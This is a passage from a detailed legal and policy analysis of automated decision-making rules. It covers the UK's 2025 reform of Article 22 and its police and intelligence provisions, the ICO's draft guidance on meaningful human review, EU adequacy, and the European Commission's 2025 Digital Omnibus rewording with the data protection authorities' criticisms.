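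This argument holds for corrupt officers, but recorded reasons have other uses. An auditor might want to know how often honest officers open a file only because software has flagged the person, which the time and the officer's name won't show. The EDPB warned that without a recorded justification, both the force and the regulator could find it harder to check whether access was lawful.

### National security and the intelligence services

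Section 88 of the 2025 Act gave police a broader exemption for national security. Where national security requires it, a force may set aside all the data subject rights in the chapter that contains sections 50A to 50D. This seems to include the human reconsideration that section 50C(3) requires. Section 50C's own exemption also covers national security, so a force that could use either exemption could avoid the reconsideration by choosing the broader one. The new exemption can also restrict some of the ICO's powers to inspect and enforce. The EDPB pointed out that the European Commission had not mentioned the new exemption when proposing to renew the free flow of data to the UK.

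In the part of the Data Protection Act that covers the intelligence services, section 96 still gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions, with exceptions such as decisions that a law authorises. Section 97 lets them ask for some of those decisions to be reconsidered. The 2025 Act changed both sections so that they now apply only to decisions "based on entirely automated processing", meaning that the process includes no opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence the decision.

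Under section 96, a decision is not entirely automated if a person had an opportunity to reject it, even if they didn't use it. Suppose software recommends that an agency refuse 300 people security clearance, and an analyst has an hour to reject any name on the list. She opens none of the files, and the refusals take effect. Nobody was meaningfully involved under the police test, but because the analyst could have rejected each refusal, section 96 does not treat them as entirely automated, and the people refused cannot rely on section 97. Uber's reviewers in Kraków would probably have passed the section 96 test too.

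Intelligence agencies therefore remain under a general restriction that no longer applies to police, but they can avoid it by giving someone a token role in the decision. Before the change, these sections did not define "solely", so a person affected by a decision could argue that a token review did not count as human involvement.

Some police work can now come under the intelligence rules. Section 89 lets the Secretary of State designate specific data use that a police body, such as Counter Terrorism Policing, carries out jointly with an intelligence service. DSIT wanted to reduce the difficulty of working under two regimes. The designation must be for safeguarding national security, and ministers must first name the police body in regulations. The EDPB accepted that these restrictions were significant, but wanted the Commission to check that the arrangement did not spread to ordinary serious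 crime. If it did, police could use the weaker test of human involvement in those cases too.

### How the UK rule compares with EU police law

Article 11 of the EU police directive still allows solely automated decisions with serious effects only under a law that provides safeguards, whatever data the decisions use. The UK now requires a law or explicit consent, and only for decisions based on sensitive data. The EDPB says consent should not be a legal ground for police use of data. In its opinion on the UK, it concluded that people "generally lose the right" not to face automated police decisions.

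Sections 50A to 50D contain no equivalent of the directive's ban on discriminatory profiling. The police rules they replaced did not have one either, so people in the UK must rely on equality and human rights law for protection against such profiling. The EDPB expects a person to be able to learn why a decision went against them, but section 50C requires only "information about decisions", which may mean less.

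The EDPB's sharpest criticism is that section 50C(3) allows human review to take place after a decision has been acted on. It cited a 2022 CJEU judgment on software that checks airline passengers' booking data for possible terrorists and serious criminals. The EDPB reads the judgment as requiring a meaningful human review before anyone acts on a match. The judgment interpreted a different directive and does not bind the UK, but it is relevant because a person whom police have wrongly stopped gains little if an officer discovers the error later.

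None of this led the EDPB to call UK protection inadequate. It welcomed the continuing alignment between the two systems and asked the Commission to explain its reasoning more fully and monitor what happens. On 19 December 2025, the Commission renewed its approval for both general and police data because it found UK safeguards "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, according to the European Commission's *Commission renews decisions to allow for the free and safe flow* (2025). The Commission was assessing UK data protection law as a whole, so a country can drop the ban in Article 11 and still be approved. The draft the EDPB examined would keep police data flowing until 27 December 2031.

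## The UK rules in force since February 2026

The European Commission renewed its approval in December 2025, seven weeks before the UK's new rules on automated decisions took effect, so it could assess only the text of the Act. The rules have now been in force for ten months, but there is still little evidence of how they work in practice. The ICO has not finished its guidance, and no court appears to have ruled on the new articles.

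### Which decisions stay under the old law

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* brought section 80 into force on 5 February 2026. Under regulation 5, the date of the decision determines which rule applies. If a bank's software refused a customer a loan on 4 February under the contract exception, she keeps the old right to human intervention even if she asks for it in March. A customer refused on 6 February has the Article 22C safeguards instead. For earlier decisions, benefit claimants keep the protections in section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018, including the month to ask for reconsideration, and people affected by police decisions keep those in section 50.

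Regulation 5 preserves the old law for decisions to which Article 22(3), section 14 or section 50(2) applied. Those provisions covered only decisions made under an exception to the ban, which leaves a small gap: regulation 5 does not mention decisions that broke the ban because no exception applied. The explanatory note is broader, and states that the changes apply only to decisions taken on or after commencement. British courts also presume that new legislation does not excuse past breaches unless Parliament clearly intended it to. A driver unlawfully suspended by an app in 2025 could therefore probably still rely on the ban.

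The same regulations brought in two powers that could help the ICO in disputes about token review. It can now require an organisation to provide a report and issue interview notices, which oblige people to answer its questions. The first Amsterdam court simply accepted Uber's description of what its staff did. In a similar case, the ICO could ask the staff how many cases they opened and how many outcomes they changed.

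### How the ICO tests human involvement

The ICO published its draft guidance on 31 March 2026. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the ICO's summary of the reform as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". The ICO reads the Act much as Public Law Project did, rather than as Baroness Jones described it to peers.

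The ICO proposes five criteria for meaningful involvement in a chapter of the draft, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. The person involved should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
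- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

Much of this comes from the Article 29 Working Party's old guidelines. It also brings back the requirement for a competent reviewer that Baroness Jones proposed in opposition but left out of the Act when she was a minister.

The ICO revives this standard only as advice, though. It uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice, as Rijo (2026) explains in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, and all five criteria come under "should". The controller "must" make sure that human involvement is active and comes before it applies the decision to the person, and it must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. An employer could still argue that an untrained reviewer was actively involved. The argument might well fail, but the ICO has not ruled it out.

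The ICO does not accept spot checks as meaningful human involvement. If an employer has someone look at one rejection in twenty, the other nineteen are still solely automated. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count either. In one ICO example, a bank's software sets customers' credit limits from their spending and repayment history, and an employee looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO treats the software's decision as solely automated despite the appeals process.

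The ICO's example of meaningful human involvement is less useful. A clocking-in system flags that an employee has been late a set number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The example leaves out what the manager considered besides the record of lateness, and whether the manager ever decides against a warning. Those details distinguish a real review from the one in Kraków. Without them, an employer with a token reviewer could describe its process in the same words.

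### What the ICO counts as a significant decision

The law does not define "decision". The ICO takes it to mean a conclusion, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence what someone does or engage a person's rights. A credit score fits this definition if a lender acts on it. The ICO also mentions credit scoring in another chapter, *What is ADM?* (2026), to illustrate how automated decisions can involve machine learning. This suggests that the ICO would follow the CJEU's SCHUFA judgment, although it does not commit itself to doing so.

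The ICO also excludes cases where software merely applies a simple rule that a person set in advance, because it regards the person as having made the decision. Its example is a shop's system that accepts some payment cards and rejects others. By contrast, a lettings platform that weighs someone's rental history, ratings from landlords and payment behaviour before refusing a lease makes the decision itself.

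Many serious decisions fall between these two easy cases. Suppose a benefit office's software cuts payments whenever a claimant misses two appointments. A person set that rule, and the software only counts missed appointments. Under the payment card reasoning, the cut might not be an automated decision, and the claimant would have none of the new safeguards. Yet the ICO also writes that a system need not be complex to come within the rules. It is unclear whether the ICO would still treat a speed camera fine as an automated decision, as the Working Party did. This exclusion could narrow the new articles more than anything else in the draft, because simple rules are easy to write and to apply to large numbers of people.

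The ICO is more generous to individuals on what counts as a significant decision. It includes freezing a bank account for suspected fraud, and says that dynamic pricing may qualify, as may a children's game that profiles players to keep them playing. Video recommendations usually don't qualify. The same decision may affect some people significantly but not others, so a controller that cannot confidently tell them apart should give everyone the safeguards.

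### What each safeguard requires

Article 22C lists four safeguards in a few lines. The draft chapter on them, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), is much more detailed and again separates duties from recommendations.

| Safeguard | What the ICO says a controller must do | What it adds as good practice |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Explain the actual decision, the reasons for it, its impact and how to challenge it | Name the factors that contributed, any profiling and any data from another organisation; keep an audit trail |
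| Representations | Let people give their view and supply anything the controller missed | Make this quick and easy |
| Human intervention | Have a person review the decision, with the possibility of changing it | Use a trained reviewer with authority and all the data; record the review |
| Contesting the decision | Set up a way to challenge the decision and tell people about it | Allow for the response deadlines when designing the process |

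The first row matters most. Article 22C requires "information about decisions", and Public Law Project feared that a public body might satisfy this with a general statement in an online privacy notice. The ICO rejects that reading. For a refused loan, it suggests the applicant might need to know what data the lender used, what period the data covered and which risk factors the system identified. This is close to the explanation that the CJEU required in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, and to the personalised explanation that peers failed to add to the bill. If the ICO keeps this part of the draft and enforces it, many people will learn more about automated refusals than they did under Article 22.

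Article 22C does not repeat the word "meaningful", so the Act left open whether human intervention could be a formality. The ICO says that it "cannot be tokenistic". It tells controllers to monitor the results of human reviews, because frequent reversals may mean that the system is faulty. It does not warn them about reviewers who never reverse a decision, although that is a more likely sign of a token review.

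A controller must respond within a month, or within three if the case is complex or the person has made several requests. That may be tolerable for a credit card application, but the ICO's examples include a frozen bank account and a hospital system that sorts incoming patients by urgency. A right to human review within a month is useless to a patient in an emergency department. Article 22B would restrict the hospital's decision in advance because it would use health data. The bank customer has no such protection, and she may have no access to her money while she waits. The ICO warns that people in financial difficulty and people with certain disabilities may be less able to challenge a decision.

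### The guidance is still a draft

The consultation closed on 29 May 2026. The final guidance was still forthcoming on 13 November, according to the ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026). The ICO's timetable, on a page called *Technology*, gave winter 2026 for publication, although in August the law firm Arnold & Porter had expected the guidance that summer (*UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, 2026).

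Before the consultation, the ICO told organisations that it might publish their responses in full or in summary. It seems to have done neither, so outsiders can only guess which parts of the draft respondents disputed. Employers and human rights groups would presumably disagree about the ban on spot checks and the exclusion for simple rules.

Until the ICO completes its update, controllers can consult the draft guidance or the previous guidance on Article 22, which remains available. Ministers had justified the reform largely by the need for clarity, but for most of its first year controllers had only provisional guidance on what "meaningful" meant.

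The ICO was also under pressure to help the economy when it produced the draft. In January 2026, the Technology Secretary and the Business Secretary jointly asked it for a plan to enable safe AI-powered innovation. The ICO published its response on 29 May, the day the consultation closed, and listed the code of practice on AI among its priorities for the coming year. There is no evidence that the request weakened the draft, which came out later and is in most respects more demanding than the wording of the Act. A better test of the request's effect will be whether the final version is as demanding.

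On 30 September 2026, a new Information Commission took over the ICO's functions and existing powers, according to the government's announcement, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The new body calls itself the Information Commission's Office, which keeps the initials ICO.

### The statutory code

During the debates on the bill, the government promised peers a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Ministers then made regulations, in force since 12 May 2026, that require the regulator to prepare a code on the use of personal data in AI and automated decision-making, including guidance on children's data. Arnold & Porter explain that the regulations place no new obligations on businesses. The firm expects the code to take effect in 2027.

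In an April 2026 letter, summarised in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026), Murray called such codes "authoritative, non-binding guidance", which slightly understates their legal force. A company does not break the law merely by departing from a code, but courts must take it into account where it is relevant, and so must the regulator when it enforces the law. If the five criteria for human involvement move from the guidance into the code, an employer with an untrained reviewer will find it much harder to argue that training is optional.

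Murray also wrote that the code would not cover the intelligence services, and the panel that reviews it may not consider national security. The code will therefore not address the weaker test of human involvement in section 96, which is met if a person has the opportunity to reject a decision, even if they don't use it. The code should cover the police, whose rules the draft guidance leaves to a separate guide.

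The ICO is still gathering material for the code. On 8 October 2026, it asked for evidence on AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks such as booking, buying or sharing data on someone's behalf. Rijo reports that automated decisions are one of six themes in the 37-page document, and that the ICO asks organisations how they handle such decisions. It accepted responses until 20 November. Agents make it harder to tell who made a decision. The ICO's test depends on identifying a moment at which an employee could have reviewed a recommendation, and there may be no single such moment if a landlord's AI agent shortlists tenants, rejects the others and replies to them.

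Ministers do not appear to have used their powers under Article 22D to define meaningful involvement or significant effects. Lord Clement-Jones had wanted a definition, or a published reason for not having one, within six months of the Act. Nearly eighteen months after Royal Assent, neither exists, and the ICO is defining these terms instead, which Baroness Jones had said ministers might do by regulation. This may be better for people affected by automated decisions, because the ICO's criteria are stricter than anything ministers have proposed. A future Secretary of State could still override those criteria by regulation.

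### Are organisations automating more?

The best evidence on how organisations behave comes from recruitment, and most of it predates the new law. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO spoke to about 30 employers that use automated tools in hiring. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes the ICO's main finding that many were "likely relying on solely automated decisions". According to Arnold & Porter, several did not realise or did not acknowledge this, and candidates were not properly told.

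Those conversations all took place while Article 22 was still in force. Unless an exception covered them, these employers were probably breaking a ban that some of them didn't know applied to them. Because they had already shifted to automation, the finding is poor evidence that the reform caused the shift. It better supports the view that the ban restrained British employers very little. For many of them, the Act's main effect may have been to legalise what they were already doing, provided they tell candidates and offer a review.

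Employers seem poorly prepared to comply with Article 22C. An employer that wrongly believes its recruiters make the decisions will not send rejected candidates the required information. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also notes evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

The recruitment finding comes from only thirty employers, and the ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026) states that they took part voluntarily. Firms with something to hide had good reason to decline, so the true position could be worse. But the ICO approached organisations it thought might be automating recruitment, so the finding does not describe employers in general.

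There seems to be no comparable evidence for other sectors. No bank, insurer or government department appears to have announced replacing human decisions with automated ones because of the Act. A company would have little reason to announce such a change, and the Act does not require it to register one.

### Complaints and enforcement

There is also no known ICO penalty or reported court case under Articles 22B or 22C. Few would be expected so soon. OQ waited more than five years for the SCHUFA judgment, and the Dutch authority took six years to fine Uber.

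Complaint figures, when they are published, may be a poor guide to how much trouble automated decisions are causing. In June 2026, Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported that critics were threatening the ICO with legal action. They accused it of ignoring thousands of data protection complaints and compared its new method of sorting them to a "digital bin". The accusation covers complaints of every kind and does not show how many were about automated decisions. Since 19 June 2026, controllers have also had a statutory duty to handle complaints themselves. If more people now complain to the company first, fewer complaints may reach the ICO, even if automated decisions are causing more trouble.

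To find out whether the reform has changed anything, researchers would need to know how many significant decisions organisations made without meaningful human involvement before and after February 2026. Nobody seems to have counted the earlier decisions. It would also help to know how many people ask for human intervention and how often the reviewer changes the result. Controllers who follow the ICO's draft will collect these figures, but they have no duty to publish them. Without the figures, a lack of complaints could mean that the safeguards work or that few people have heard of them.

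### What the EU could do

The strongest outside limit on the UK is its need to keep receiving personal data from the EU. The Commission's two renewed adequacy decisions, which allow these transfers, run until 27 December 2031. One covers general data and the other covers police data. The original decisions, adopted in June 2021, were due to last four years but were extended by six months while Parliament finished the Act.

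The Commission renewed its approval even though the UK Parliament had lifted most of the ban on automated decisions. It had already approved Japan in 2019, although Japan's general data protection law contained no equivalent of Article 22. It reasoned that if a company in the EU collected someone's data there, that company would normally take any automated decision about the person and would be bound by the GDPR. The same applies to much of the data sent to Britain. A British lender that offers loans to people in France also has to comply with the GDPR.

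When a French police force sends a suspect's file to a British one, sections 50A to 50D of the Data Protection Act 2018 govern any automated decisions the British force makes using it. The European Data Protection Board's criticism of reviews that take place only after police have acted is therefore more serious than its general approval suggests.

The EDPB was also uneasy about the ministerial powers to change the rules by regulation, and in its opinions of October 2025 it asked the Commission to monitor them. A regulation that treated token human review as meaningful would be the most obvious reason to reconsider the UK's approval. The GDPR requires the Commission to monitor developments in approved countries, review each approval at least every four years, and suspend or repeal it if protection is no longer adequate.

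Someone in the EU could also challenge the approval without waiting for the Commission. A national court that doubted its validity would have to refer the case to the CJEU. In 2015 and 2020, the CJEU struck down arrangements for sending data to the United States, in cases that were mainly about surveillance. The new national security exemption for British police looks more vulnerable to that kind of challenge than Article 22C, although a court that examined the exemption would probably look at automated police decisions too.

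The risk of losing the approval should make ministers cautious about loosening the rules further. By DSIT's estimates, losing it would cost the UK far more than the AI measures would bring in, so even a modest chance of suspension would be worth taking only for a large benefit. But the Commission compares UK law with EU law as it stands at the time of the review, so Britain will have more room to relax its rules if the EU relaxes Article 22.

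## The European Commission's 2025 proposal to reword Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed a rewording of Article 22 that would loosen the limits on automated decisions much less than the British reform did. A controller would still need a contract, an authorising law or the person's explicit consent before letting software make a significant decision about them, so a company could not rely on its legitimate interests alone. But the Commission wanted to make the contract exception easier to use, and to replace the individual's right not to be subject to such decisions with a statement of when controllers may make them.

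### How the proposal came about

In September 2024, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) cites this report and Enrico Letta's report on the single market for the view that the build-up of EU rules has sometimes harmed competitiveness.

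On 11 February 2025, the Commission announced a programme to simplify EU law in its paper *A simpler and faster Europe*. In March, national leaders asked the Commission to keep "stress-testing" EU legislation, and on 23 October they called for more simplification packages, including one on digital rules. The Commission published the Digital Omnibus on 19 November. An omnibus bill amends many laws at once, and this package contains two: COM(2025) 837, which would amend the GDPR and other laws on data and cybersecurity, and a separate regulation that would amend the AI Act.

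The package's stated purpose was competitiveness, but the memorandum gives little sign that Article 22 was holding businesses back. The Commission reported that people it consulted generally found the GDPR "balanced and sound". The concerns it mentions came mainly from smaller companies and associations that use little data, often at low risk. Those organisations seldom need Article 22 changed, because it covers only decisions that seriously affect someone. In its summary of the GDPR amendments, the Commission explains the changes on personal data, scientific research, AI training and data breaches, but does not mention automated decisions.

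The Commission received 718 responses to three consultations it held on simplification in the spring of 2025, and 513 more to a call for evidence on the omnibus itself. That call closed on 14 October, five weeks before the Commission published the proposal.

### The savings and the missing impact assessment

The Commission expected COM(2025) 837 to save businesses, public administrations and citizens at least €1 billion a year, plus a one-off saving of €1 billion. It put the total at €5 billion or more over the three years to 2029. Three years at the minimum annual rate plus the one-off saving come to €4 billion, and the memorandum does not explain the difference.

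The memorandum also does not attribute any of this saving to Article 22. The fuller cost analysis is in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). When the Commission presented the package to member states on 1 December, its slides included an estimate that a single portal for reporting cyber incidents would save about €41.5 million a year, but gave no figure for the change to automated decisions. The British government's estimate of £64 a year for each affected business was weak, but critics could at least check its assumptions.

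The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment. It said the amendments were "targeted and technical" and that there were no different policy options it could meaningfully compare. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, rejected this reasoning and accused the Commission of using a type of bill meant for minor technical amendments to make comprehensive changes.

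The Commission's reason for not doing an impact assessment is unconvincing, at least for Article 22. It could have kept the ban and clarified only the contract exception, put the clarification in a recital, or left the text alone and issued guidelines. According to its own memorandum, stakeholders often wanted clarity about how the rules apply more than changes to the rules. An impact assessment could have compared these options and estimated how many more decisions companies would automate under each.

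### The old and new wording

The Commission's text replaces the first two paragraphs of Article 22. The table compares them with the existing wording.

| | Article 22 now | The Commission's text |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | The data subject has "the right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. | Such a decision "may be based solely on automated processing, including profiling, only where" one of three conditions applies. |
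| Contract | The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract. | The decision must be necessary for the contract, "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". |
| Authorising law | The right does not apply if EU or national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. | The same condition |
| Consent | The right does not apply if the person explicitly consents. | The same condition |

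The Commission left the third and fourth paragraphs of Article 22 unchanged, so people could still ask for human intervention and contest an automated decision, and the stricter rule for special category data would remain.

However, those two paragraphs refer to the cases listed in "paragraph 2", and the Commission's text moves that list into paragraph 1 without replacing paragraph 2. The mistake is surprising in a proposal intended to make the law clearer, but a court would almost certainly read the references as pointing to the new list, since nobody suggests that the Commission meant to abolish the safeguards.

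The Commission proposed the same changes for the EU's own institutions, which have a separate data protection law. The police directive would stay as it is for now, but a recital refers to "necessary adaptations" to it after the GDPR amendments pass. It does not specify whether these would affect the ban on automated police decisions.

### From a right to a permission

Read literally, the new opening wouldn't make any more decisions lawful. It would let a controller automate a decision "only where" the decision meets one of three conditions, which rules out all others. In SCHUFA, the CJEU had already read the old text as a ban, so a controller with no contract, law or consent to rely on would break the law under either version. The new text would at least make clear that the conditions apply whether or not anyone objects.

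The rewording could affect how courts apply the conditions, because they usually interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly but may be more generous with a list of things a controller is free to do. The Commission seems to have wanted this. In its slides for member states, *Digital Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), it described its aim as moving "from a prohibition with exceptions to a possibility with conditions". It said that some interpretations of the ban had been so restrictive that they impeded automation even where the necessary safeguards were in place, but it gave no example.

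The Commission was entitled to propose this because EU legislators can change a rule after the CJEU has interpreted it. But an amendment intended to make courts and regulators less strict is more than a technical clarification, even if the list of lawful grounds stays the same.

The proposal also drops the reference to the individual's right from the opening of Article 22. The GDPR lets people go to court if a controller has infringed their "rights", so a company could argue that the new first paragraph only regulates controllers and gives individuals nothing to enforce. The argument would probably fail, because the article would stay in the GDPR's chapter on the rights of the data subject, but the existing text rules it out.

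### A loan that a human could easily decide

The change to the contract exception matters more in practice. Suppose a small lender receives 15 business loan applications a month from sole traders, and its loan officer can read each one properly in an hour. The lender decides to let software accept or refuse the applications instead, without using special category data or asking for consent.

At present the lender would probably fail the Article 29 Working Party's necessity test, because its loan officer is an effective and less intrusive alternative. Under the Commission's text, the officer's availability would no longer be enough on its own to rule out the exception. Whether the lender could then automate the decision would depend on what "necessary" still required.

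The word "necessary" might still require a reason to automate, such as more applications than staff can handle. On that reading, the new clause would rule out only the extreme argument that automation is never necessary if a human could conceivably do the job. That would change little, because the Working Party had already accepted that a large volume of applications could justify automation. The small lender, with its 15 applications, would still have to keep its loan officer or ask applicants for consent.

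Alternatively, "necessary" might describe only the decision, however the lender makes it. Nobody can grant a loan without deciding whether to lend, so every lender would meet the condition for every application, and the small lender could automate at once.

Recital 38 of the proposal supports this second, broader reading. Under the recital, a controller should use the less intrusive option where several "automated processing solutions" are equally effective. The lender would therefore have to compare different software, but would not have to consider whether its loan officer could make the decision instead.

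Hiring raises the same problem. A company with 12 applicants could have a manager read all the applications in a morning. Today it would struggle to show that it needed software to reject 11 of them, and it could seldom rely on the applicants' consent. Under the broader reading, the company could let software make the choice, arguing that it has to choose someone before it can offer a contract. Rejected applicants could ask for human intervention, but only after the software had turned them down.

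The amendment would clarify the law for a bank with 100,000 online applications, which already had a good case for automating. It would probably also make lawful automated decisions that are now unlawful for a small lender or a company with 12 applicants. Public bodies deciding on benefits would gain little, because a benefit is not a contract and they would still need a law that authorises the automated decision.

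### The advice of the data protection authorities

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion on the omnibus on 10 February 2026. They supported its aims of simplifying compliance and strengthening competitiveness. They asked for amendments to the proposed wording of Article 22, but strongly urged legislators to reject the omnibus's narrower definition of personal data.

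*EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 2/2026* (2026) recommends keeping the prohibition and stating explicitly that a significant decision "shall not be based solely on automated processing, including profiling, unless" one of the exceptions applies. The authorities thought this would prevent overly broad interpretations of when controllers may automate decisions. They also wanted a recital to confirm that Article 22 still gives people a right they can invoke. Their wording would settle whether the article is a ban as clearly as the Commission's would, without giving courts a reason to relax it, so clarity alone can't justify the Commission's choice.

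The EDPB and EDPS understood the proposed wording of the contract exception to mean only that the theoretical possibility of a human decision should not rule out automation, and they welcomed that clarification. But they thought that putting "necessary" next to "regardless of whether" would cause confusion, and might give the false impression that controllers may automate decisions whenever there is a contract.

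The authorities proposed moving the "regardless" clause from the article to the recital and adding the words "automated or not" to the recital's comparison. Automation would then be necessary only if the controller had no equally effective and less intrusive means available, including a human decision. The small lender would again have to explain why its loan officer would not be an adequate alternative. It might reply that software is faster and cheaper and therefore more effective. The authorities did not define "effective", so their amendment would restore the comparison with a human but leave unclear whether that argument would succeed.

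They also pointed out that other parts of the GDPR would continue to limit automation, including the principle of data minimisation, which requires controllers to use no more personal data than they need. But this principle does little to protect an applicant's interest in having a person decide, because software that scores ten facts about her may use less personal data than an officer who reads her whole file and telephones her.

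The joint opinion also expressed regret that the Commission had not made a full impact assessment, and criticised it for giving too little thought to how some changes would affect fundamental rights. If the amendments pass, the authorities want the next regular review of the GDPR to examine those effects, though companies would already have been using the new rules by then.

### Critics and supporters

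Digital-rights groups were less willing to treat the changes as clarifications. In February 2026, EDRi (2026), a European network of such groups, argued that most of the data protection amendments went beyond simplification and altered people's substantive rights. It feared that the GDPR would come to rely on companies' own judgement and on managing harm after it occurs. In a March position paper, EDRi (2026) said the new Article 22 would be weaker as a "structural safeguard" and that the contract change would greatly expand controllers' discretion.

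EDRi's objection to the contract change is well founded if courts adopt the broader reading of "necessary". Its objection to the new opening is harder to assess, because the harm depends on how judges respond to a change of tone. The three conditions would still be a structural safeguard, which works even when nobody complains.

Writing for the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), Naranjo and Day (2026) warned in *Digital Omnibus Moves Forward, Trampling Fundamental Rights* that organisations could use automated decisions more intensively, and recalled the Dutch welfare scandal. They also expected people to have less of a right to object to automated decisions, for example on job applications. The proposal supports their point about jobs better than their point about welfare, because welfare offices could not use the wider contract exception. Those offices would gain only if courts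 became more willing to accept that a vaguely worded law authorised automation.

The contract exception mattered more to workers' organisations than to most other groups, because nearly everything an employer decides about a worker relates to a contract. On the broader reading, the exception could cover decisions about pay, shifts, warnings and dismissal. AK Europa described the whole package as a weakening of standards that serve the common good, under the guise of simplification.

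Business groups generally wanted clearer rules on automated decisions, and some asked for wording that would prevent over-reach. The main argument for their side, made in the Commission's slides, is that the contract exception is almost useless, however good the safeguards, if regulators reject automation merely because a human could have made the decision. A company may then add a token human reviewer, a problem British ministers had also complained about.

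The complaint is reasonable against an extreme interpretation, but the Working Party's test was milder. Under that test, a bank with thousands of applications a day could argue that having a human decide was not an effective alternative. Only companies that could have used human decision-makers effectively needed the Commission's wording.

### The limit on requests for access

Another amendment in the package, concerning the right of access in Article 15, could have made Article 22 harder to enforce. The CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that this right includes an explanation of an automated decision. Article 12(5) already lets controllers charge a fee for, or refuse, a request that is "manifestly unfounded or excessive".

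The Commission wanted controllers to be able to do the same if someone abused the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data". Some people make a request hoping the controller will refuse, so that they can demand compensation, or offer to withdraw the request in return for money. In the slides, the Commission likened this to blackmail.

But the amendment's wording could also cover people who need their data for a legitimate purpose. For example, a dismissed driver may want to know why the platform's software flagged her so that she can bring an employment claim, and the platform could reply that such a claim has nothing to do with data protection. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a statement by the privacy campaign group noyb, warned that the limit would probably exclude requests made for journalism, research or legal action.

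If the driver wants an explanation so that she can contest the decision under Article 22(3), she could answer that her purpose is to exercise a data protection right. However, she would have to know this and be prepared to argue it, and the platform could withhold the information until a regulator or court intervened. The CJEU held in October 2023 that people may request their data for reasons other than checking whether its use is lawful, and need not give any reason. The EDPB and EDPS noted that the GDPR protects people's fundamental rights generally, not only the right to data protection.

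The Commission also wanted to make it easier for controllers to prove that a request was excessive. They would need only "reasonable grounds to believe" it was excessive, and a recital would have treated "overly broad and undifferentiated" requests as excessive. This would be a problem for the driver, who has to ask broadly because she doesn't know what data the platform holds or which of its systems assessed her. The EDPB and EDPS wanted to delete both phrases and let people clarify a request before the controller rejected it.

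They accepted that controllers needed protection from abuse, but wanted the test to be whether the person had an abusive intention, such as to harm the controller. An adviser to the CJEU, Advocate General Szpunar, had suggested a similar test in September 2025 when interpreting the existing law. If he was right, controllers could already refuse the requests that the Commission compared to blackmail, provided they could prove that intention.

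The member states' negotiators moved in the same direction. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated ten days after the joint opinion, drops the test of purpose. A controller could refuse a request only if it demonstrated an "abusive intention", for example because someone had sent many nearly identical requests solely to cause damage. Gathering evidence for an employment dispute would not meet that description. A platform might still accuse a driver of provoking a refusal to claim compensation, but it would have to prove this.

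The Commission proposed to excuse some controllers, such as small craft businesses, from telling customers what they probably already know about the use of their data. The exemption would not apply to controllers that make automated decisions under Article 22. They would still have to give people general information about such decisions from the start, though people would usually need to make an access request to find out what had happened in their own case.

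### Four workplace cases under the proposed rules

The Commission had not made a full impact assessment, so the researchers Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas Le Bonniec carried out a limited one for the European Trade Union Institute. They examined how four cases in which workers had won in court or regulators had acted against employers might have turned out under the omnibus. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes the results for Uber and Ola drivers.

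The researchers concluded that the companies would have had more grounds to resist the drivers' access requests, for instance by arguing that the drivers wanted evidence for an employment dispute. Drivers might have needed to make more precise requests, challenge refusals or pay for legal help to obtain information the company already had. Ponce Del Castillo writes that a worker may be "right about unlawful surveillance and still be unable to prove it".

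Uber lost the case about deactivated accounts against three of the four drivers, having relied on the claim that humans had reviewed the decisions. Under the Commission's text, it could also have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with the drivers, even though its staff could have made the decisions. The researchers thought this would have strengthened Uber's position.

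They are probably right, but Uber might still have lost. The contract exception would still have required the Article 22(3) safeguards, and nobody had heard the drivers' side. The dispute would have shifted from whether Uber could automate the deactivations to whether it had offered a proper review. To prove it had not, the drivers would again have needed evidence about what Uber's reviewers did.

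The researchers chose cases that workers or regulators had won, so their study can show how the amendments might have weakened a successful claim, but not how often this would happen. The study also tests a limit on access that national negotiators had begun to abandon in February, nine months before Turki's article appeared. Its findings on access are therefore better evidence of the risks the Commission was willing to take than of what workers will face if the law passes.

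## How member states and Parliament reworked the proposal in 2026

The Commission's rewording of Article 22 can become law only if the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states meet, agree on the same text. Each first adopts its own position, and the two then negotiate a compromise, with the Commission taking part. The member states agreed their position, known as a mandate, on 21 October 2026, but Parliament has not yet adopted one. Article 22 therefore still applies unchanged.

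The governments' drafts reversed most of the Commission's proposed changes to Article 22 and put the individual's right back at the start of the article. They kept the idea that a company may automate a decision about a contract even if an employee could have made it, but expressed it mainly in a recital.

### The drafts of February and April

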